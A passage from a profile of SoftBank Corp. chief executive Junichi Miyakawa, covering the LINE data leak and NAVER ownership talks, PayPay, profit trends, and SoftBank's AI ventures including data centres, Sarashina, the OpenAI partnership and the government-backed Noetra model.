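Connecting services usually means connecting their data, and LINE's handling of data was a problem from the start. LINE had belonged to NAVER, South Korea's largest search company, before merging with Z Holdings in March 2021. SoftBank and NAVER each took half of a new company, A Holdings, which controlled the enlarged Z Holdings. Immediately after the merger, the Japanese authorities issued LINE administrative guidance, a formal but non-binding instruction, over its handling of personal information.

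That year, Miyakawa wrote that Z Holdings had made data governance its highest priority. In the same message, he said SoftBank was pressing the company to produce benefits from the merger faster. He also welcomed closer work with NAVER, including on cloud computing.

In October 2023 Z Holdings, LINE and Yahoo Japan merged into LY Corporation. The next month LY disclosed that an intruder might have obtained about 440,000 items of personal data, a figure it later raised to more than 500,000. The attack began with malware on a computer at a contractor for NAVER's cloud subsidiary. LINE's internal systems still shared an employee login system with that subsidiary, so the intruder could move from the subsidiary's network into LINE's.

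The communications ministry gave LY guidance in March 2024 and again in April. It asked LY to separate its systems from NAVER's, supervise its contractors properly, and have its parent companies review their capital relationship. The ministry reasoned that LY was badly placed to supervise NAVER as a supplier while NAVER owned half of LY's parent.

As a result, the security failure led to negotiations over who should own LINE, with Miyakawa leading for SoftBank. He said in May 2024 that SoftBank was discussing the shareholding with NAVER at LY's request, but that it would be difficult to reach an agreement by 1 July, when LY had to report to the ministry. A Holdings was split evenly, so even a small sale by NAVER would have given SoftBank the majority. Many South Koreans saw the guidance as pressure on a Korean company to give up a successful business, which also made a quick sale harder.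 In July LY reported that its parent companies did not expect to change their holdings in the short term, and that it would instead cut its technical dependence on NAVER.

Miyakawa had been a director of A Holdings since June 2021, so he was on the joint company's board before the leak and during the talks. He had left the Z Holdings partnership to Miyauchi in 2021, but in April 2025 he became A Holdings' representative director, according to SoftBank. The new post makes him directly responsible for SoftBank's side of the partnership, including any future talks with NAVER about ownership.

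LY has continued to expand. In July 2026, it and the investment firm Bain Capital formally offered to take the price-comparison company Kakaku.com private, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、カカクコムを非公開化するTOBを正式提案* (2026).

### PayPay

PayPay is the best evidence that Beyond Carrier can produce profits. In the year to March 2021 it handled 3.2 trillion yen in payments, 2.6 times as much as the year before but only about 1% of consumer spending in Japan. It charged small shops nothing for processing payments until October 2021. The plan was to become part of people's daily spending first and then earn money from fees, credit, insurance and investments. By Miyakawa's figures, it had around 50 million users and nearly 70% of Japan's QR code payment market by 2022.

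PayPay made an operating profit for a second consecutive quarter in July to September 2024, according to Quartr's *SoftBank (9434) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Miyakawa joined PayPay's board in June 2025. In the six months to September 2026, SoftBank's financial segment, which includes PayPay, earned 67 billion yen, up 74% from a year earlier, as customers spent more through QR codes and credit cards.

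SoftBank is trying to expand PayPay's use in shops. In July 2026 SoftBank, PayPay and Sumitomo Mitsui Card agreed to invest a total of 300 billion yen in Seven & i Holdings, the owner of 7-Eleven.

### Profits since 2021

SoftBank's operating income was 970.8 billion yen in the year that ended just before Miyakawa took over, close to the target of 1 trillion yen it had announced in 2019. But competition had forced down mobile prices that spring, and he expected the cuts to reduce the consumer division's operating income by about 70 billion yen in his first year. He hoped to offset this with growth elsewhere.

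Total profit still reached a record that year. In the following year, to March 2023, operating income passed the target, reaching about 1.06 trillion yen, but about 295 billion of this was an accounting gain from revaluing SoftBank's existing stake in PayPay when PayPay became a subsidiary. Without that gain, operating income would have been about 765 billion yen, a fifth below the level Miyakawa inherited. He had predicted in 2022 that the damage from the price cuts would peak that year.

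Operating income was about 876 billion yen in the year to March 2024 and rose 13% the year after. SoftBank then announced that it had met its medium-term targets for revenue and operating income a year early, according to SoftBank's *Junichi Miyakawa*. The operating income target was 970 billion yen, so meeting it returned profit to its level when Miyakawa became chief executive.

Growth has continued since, with operating income reaching 884.1 billion yen in the nine months to December 2025. SoftBank also raised its full-year forecast, previously 1 trillion yen. The first-half figures in the table come from Quartr for 2024, SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings* (2025) for 2025 and SoftBank's results of 9 November for 2026.

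| Six months to September | Revenue (billion yen) | Operating income (billion yen) | Operating income as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,152.1 | 585.9 | 18.6% |
| 2025 | 3,400.8 | 628.9 | 18.5% |
| 2026 | 3,798.7 | 642.1 | 16.9% |

The 2026 results were a record, but revenue grew more than five times as fast as operating income. Nearly all the increase in profit came in the first three months. From July to September, operating income rose by 1% at most. The margin probably narrowed partly because the distribution business, which resells other companies' technology, grew by 19%, and reselling usually earns little on each sale.

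Sales to business customers have done much better. In 2021, when this division was earning 107.7 billion yen a year, Miyakawa said he wanted it to earn hundreds of billions. It earned 62.2 billion yen in April to June 2026 alone, according to 李's *软银Q1营业利润3023亿日元超预期、净利润承压，AI与云业务预计维持30%增长*.

In November SoftBank raised its operating income forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.10 trillion yen to 1.16 trillion. It also raised its net income forecast from 560 billion to 610 billion, partly because of a gain from selling preferred shares in an energy company. If SoftBank meets the new forecast, operating income will have grown by about a fifth in Miyakawa's six years, or 3% a year. That is a respectable recovery given the price cuts, but slow growth for a company that no longer wants investors to see it as a telecoms operator. At the annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders had asked what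 management would do about the sluggish share price, as ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンク株主総会、AI投資は「収穫フェーズ」へ 株価低迷への見解や旺盛な需要を説明* (2026) reported.

Miyakawa has also begun to replace the generation of managers he rose alongside. In February 2026 he said that SoftBank's executive officers were 62 on average and that seven of the most senior would retire in the year beginning in April (SoftBank, 2026). By August the company had a new chief financial officer, Osamu Akiyama.

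## Leading SoftBank Corp.'s work on AI, 2023–2026

Miyakawa directs SoftBank Corp.'s AI programme as its chief executive and does not appear to hold posts in its separate AI ventures. SoftBank's official biography of him from 2025 lists two current positions besides the presidency, at A Holdings and PayPay. It lists none at SB Intuitions, the subsidiary that builds Japanese language models, or at SB OAI Japan, the joint venture with OpenAI. He was still president on 9 November 2026, when he presented the half-year results. He also promised refunds to customers who had paid shop fees while the My SoftBank account service was suspended in October, according to ケータイ Watch's *My SoftBank一時停止めぐり、ソフトバンク宮川社長「店舗手数料は返金・見直しする」* (2026).

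SoftBank announced its first generative AI projects in August 2023. That October, Miyakawa presented business customers with a plan for the infrastructure that a society using AI would need. Data centres would supply the computing power, and SoftBank's own software would divide it among customers. Language models, some Japanese and some from OpenAI, would run on this infrastructure, and SoftBank's sales force would turn them into services for companies.

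Miyakawa wants to sell all of this because data centres alone earn little. The owner usually prepares the land and building and rents them to a giant cloud company, which brings its own chips. SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) describes a "neo cloud" model in which SoftBank instead buys the chips itself and sells computing as a service. SoftBank does not say which executive gave each answer at these briefings, but Miyakawa led them and described the same strategy in his presentations. The company wants a gross profit margin of at least 30% on cloud and AI, according to SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). The neo cloud model is also riskier, because AI chips lose value much faster than buildings.

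### Sakai, Tomakomai and the base stations

In November 2025, SoftBank owned about 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. SoftBank conceded in its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025) that this was small by American standards. To expand, the company is building two large data centres, at Sakai in Osaka prefecture and Tomakomai in Hokkaido.

SoftBank plans for the Sakai centre to have a power capacity of 140 megawatts and room for 110 exaFLOPS of computing, or 110 billion billion calculations a second, according to its *Activating AI for Society* (2026). The company equates that to 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips, ten times the number of GPUs it had in late 2025, although chips differ in speed. It wants the Tomakomai centre to be several times larger. Construction there had begun by May 2025, and the site is to run entirely on renewable energy.

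SoftBank had hoped that its data centres and computing would start contributing to results in the year beginning April 2026. In May 2026 it was still "planning to launch" the Sakai centre. SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) gives no separate cost for either site. The company is setting aside 1 trillion yen over three years for all strategic investments, including AI, and expects partners and outside lenders to fund part of the data centres' cost.

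SoftBank also plans a factory at Sakai to make zinc-halogen batteries from materials available in Japan. It wants more than 100 billion yen of revenue from them by the year to March 2031. The project is outside telecoms, but electricity is one of the main limits on Japanese data centres, and lithium-ion batteries depend on imported raw materials.

The Infrinia AI Cloud OS software divides one pool of GPUs among several customers so that fewer chips sit idle. "We are not building mere data centers stacked with GPUs," Miyakawa said, according to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank delivers record revenue, maps telco strategy beyond traditional services*. Infrinia matters to his plan because anyone with enough money can buy the same chips. But it was still in beta in Japan in August 2026, and SoftBank was aiming for a full launch in the year beginning April 2027 (SoftBank, 2026).

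The most distinctive part of the programme for a telecoms company is AI-RAN, which runs AI and mobile-network software on the same servers. RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. An operator has to size this equipment for the busiest hour, which leaves much of it underused at other times. If signal processing runs as software on servers with GPUs, the operator can use the spare capacity for AI jobs and sell it. Each base station then also serves as a small data centre close to its users.

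SoftBank expects this to set its cloud apart from those of the American giants, which have no mobile networks in Japan. Its Japanese rivals KDDI and NTT have also announced plans for distributed AI computing, so SoftBank will find it harder to stand out from them. When asked about those plans, SoftBank's management said that any carrier would naturally think of the idea, and that its own advantage was five years of work and Infrinia. AI-RAN was still in preparation in May 2026, and the company's investment plan included no large sums for it.

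In July 2026 SoftBank also set up SB Neo to sell AI computing in the United States. 李 reported that the company would draw on power from the SoftBank group's energy business. The move is surprising for Miyakawa, who had concluded from Sprint that it is hard to earn a return on large investments abroad. He has tried to limit the risk. SoftBank intends to finance the project with non-recourse loans, which let lenders claim the project's assets but not the parent company's. Such lenders usually want to see long-term customer contracts first, and as of August SoftBank had not settled any. It said it might give priority to Japan if it could not raise the loans.

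### Sarashina and OpenAI

SB Intuitions builds Japanese language models called Sarashina. The largest model that SoftBank describes has 460 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Few Japanese companies could have completed a training run on that scale, according to SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2025* (2026). The commercial product is Sarashina mini, which SoftBank announced business customers could connect to their own software from 28 November 2025.

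A model's parameter count measures its size, not its quality. In February 2026, SoftBank's management acknowledged that Japan's homegrown models "lack competitiveness" compared with foreign ones. Building the 460-billion-parameter model may have helped SoftBank more by training its engineers than by giving it something to sell.

SoftBank also sells foreign models. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 and launched SB OAI Japan that November. The venture's product is Crystal intelligence, an AI service for large companies. SoftBank was testing an early version on its own staff at the time and expected it to generate workflows automatically. It planned to take on customers one company at a time and to have a sales organisation of around 1,000 people within a year. It expected most of the revenue to come from consulting and related services, and projected no loss even in the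 first year.

The first part to reach customers widely was a narrower service, Patching as a Service, which SoftBank launched in July 2026 to help companies that run critical infrastructure fix security flaws in their software. By August, a team of 1,000 was offering it. Management described it as a step towards Crystal intelligence and said it had chosen to deploy this service first because customers felt a strong sense of urgency. SoftBank said some customers were already paying, but did not name them or disclose how much they paid.

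The OpenAI partnership also raises a governance question. Son's SoftBank Group has made OpenAI central to its strategy, so it benefits when its Japanese subsidiary promotes OpenAI's products, even if the subsidiary earns little from them. SoftBank Corp. pays its parent according to use, and management has promised not to take on anything that costs more than it brings in. This is the right test for SoftBank Corp.'s other shareholders, but they cannot apply it without seeing the venture's accounts.

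### Noetra

In November 2025 SoftBank's management called computing central to national strength and said the government and companies had to build it together. In February 2026 management said it would work with the government on a Japanese model if it had the chance, which it got that summer.

On 30 June 2026, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose a SoftBank-led company to develop a domestic AI model. The ministry will provide 387.3 billion yen in the first year, according to a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). The total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, but Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that later funding depends on progress.

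The recipient is Noetra Corp. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* spells it "Noetora", and TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) reports that the company previously had another name. Its core members are SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda, and it has 44 investors, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The investors include suppliers to the carmaker and the electronics companies, the three largest banks, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and, from SoftBank's mobile competitors, Rakuten and KDDI's research arm.

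Hironobu Tamba is Noetra's president. Miyakawa appears in its launch announcement only as chief executive of one of the four core members, alongside his counterparts at the other three. SoftBank still has a large influence because it led Noetra's creation, is lending it engineers who worked on Sarashina, and has promised to provide computing.

Noetra's goal is "physical AI", systems that control robots and other machines. It plans to start with a model that reasons and understands Japanese well, with the first stage due in the year to March 2027. A model that handles text, images, video and audio together should follow by the year to March 2029. Two years after that, Noetra wants AI that understands space and the physical properties of objects well enough to work in factories and other real settings. It intends to release its models to others in stages.

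Computing capacity may be the tightest constraint on this schedule. Noetra will start on machines that Japanese providers already run. Its own system, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, is not due to start operating until June 2028, less than a year before the second target. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reported that the chips would go to Sakai, where SoftBank is building its own centre. The government will own these chips, and SoftBank says it will use its own chips mainly for its own services.

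### The case for sovereign AI

Miyakawa's first argument for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that Japan controls itself, is economic. In an interview with SoftBank Group, he said that Japan already spends about 6 trillion yen a year more on foreign digital services than it earns from selling its own, and that the gap will widen quickly as people use more foreign AI. He believes AI will be a source of wealth for the countries that own it. He also argues that a model suited to Japanese language and customs would attract more users and help AI become established in the country.

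His other argument is that much of Japan's most valuable information, including its manufacturers' know-how, is not on the web, so foreign developers have not trained on it. Miyakawa said at Noetra's launch that companies need a way to use such data securely within Japan, and SoftBank's management has said that this requires domestic models running in domestic data centres.

SoftBank accepts that foreign AI models are better, but argues that Japan has to regain ground rather than buy them, and that it can do so with its unpublished data. This is plausible for factory robots, where good training data is scarce and Japanese companies have a lot of it. It is less convincing for general language models, since American and Chinese developers also have plenty of Japanese text.

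Keeping data in Japan does not require a Japanese model either, because a foreign model can run in a Japanese data centre. SoftBank's own sovereign cloud service, for example, which it planned to launch in April 2026, uses technology from the American company Oracle. SoftBank is also working with Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary to offer domestic computing to customers who worry about sending data abroad. Management said in November 2025 that the Oracle service gives customers control over their data and over who operates the system, but that control of the technology itself was an aspiration.

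The trade argument has a similar weakness. A Japanese model would reduce payments to foreign AI companies, but Noetra will train its models on 27,500 American chips.

The better reason for a domestic model is that a foreign government can cut off access to a foreign one. News On Japan reported that, on the day METI announced its choice, Anthropic said the US government had lifted export controls on its latest model, Claude Fable 5, and that it could resume offering it. A country that depends on such models for its factories or public services would need a fallback, even a weaker one. That would justify some public spending on Noetra, though it would not make Noetra's models competitive.

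SoftBank uses OpenAI's models for work that needs the highest ability, such as advanced academic tasks, and its own Sarashina mini for routine work such as answering call-centre enquiries. It also presents its sovereign cloud as protection for Japan's important information, whereas OpenAI is pursuing artificial general intelligence. This division of work makes commercial sense, as a company gains little from using an expensive model to answer routine questions. But it leaves the most demanding work, where dependence on foreign suppliers matters most, to an American company. SoftBank plans to improve its own models, so the division may not be permanent.

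### AI risk

Miyakawa has said little in public about AI safety. In the SoftBank Group interview he acknowledged that many people worry about the risks, but called himself "generally optimistic". One reason he gave was that SoftBank has worked for years with business partners and government agencies to solve social problems with technology. That is a reason to expect useful products, but it does not address whether people can control very capable AI systems or what happens when someone misuses them.

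In the same interview, Miyakawa discussed artificial superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people. He described it as "on the horizon" and said the group wanted to use it to benefit society and to grow. He gave no date and did not say how people would keep control of it. He also imagined countries building their own AI systems, which might talk to one another, learn from one another and solve problems that people could not. Some safety researchers would see this as a risk in itself, but he mentioned it only as a benefit.

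His comments on government policy have mostly been about investment, not rules for AI developers. He is more specific about data security, which his company sells.

### The "harvest phase"

Shareholders at the annual meeting on 23 June 2026 asked about the weak share price and when SoftBank would recoup its AI spending. ケータイ Watch reported that management said demand was strong and the investments were entering a "harvest phase". Management repeated the claim with its results in August, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクQ1決算は増収増益、セブン＆アイ提携や決済強化で社会インフラ企業へ* (2026).

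Revenue growth has so far supported Miyakawa's work on AI. Cloud and AI revenue rose 31% from a year earlier in April to June and 37% over the first half of the fiscal year, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%*, which implies growth of a little over 40% in July to September. In May, SoftBank planned to double this revenue by the year ending March 2031. By August, it expected growth of about 30% a year, which would meet that target two years early, and management called the May plan conservative.

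The business is still small, however. SoftBank expects cloud and AI revenue to rise by about 174 billion yen over two years. Growth of 30% a year would imply a starting point of roughly 250 billion yen, less than 4% of the company's 7.04 trillion yen in revenue for the year to March 2026. If SoftBank achieves its 30% gross margin, the extra revenue would add about 52 billion yen in gross profit, before overheads such as sales staff, or about 5% of last year's operating income.

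AI alone cannot deliver the profit growth Miyakawa plans. He wants operating income to rise from 1.04 trillion yen to 1.7 trillion by the year to March 2031, an increase of about 657 billion. The division that sells to businesses, which includes cloud and AI, is supposed to double its profit from 192.4 billion yen. Even if it does, more than two-thirds of the increase has to come from elsewhere, mainly mobile customers, PayPay and LY. New services such as patching could add to the company's profit, since SoftBank left most of their revenue out of its forecasts.

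It is also early to talk about returns, because most of the investment is still to come. SoftBank said in May that it would choose carefully when to accelerate investment "in earnest", and its two big data centres will need far more chips than it owned in 2025. Investors can see that customers want the computing, but they cannot tell whether SoftBank earns enough from it until the company publishes its cloud and AI profit separately, after the cost of replacing those chips.
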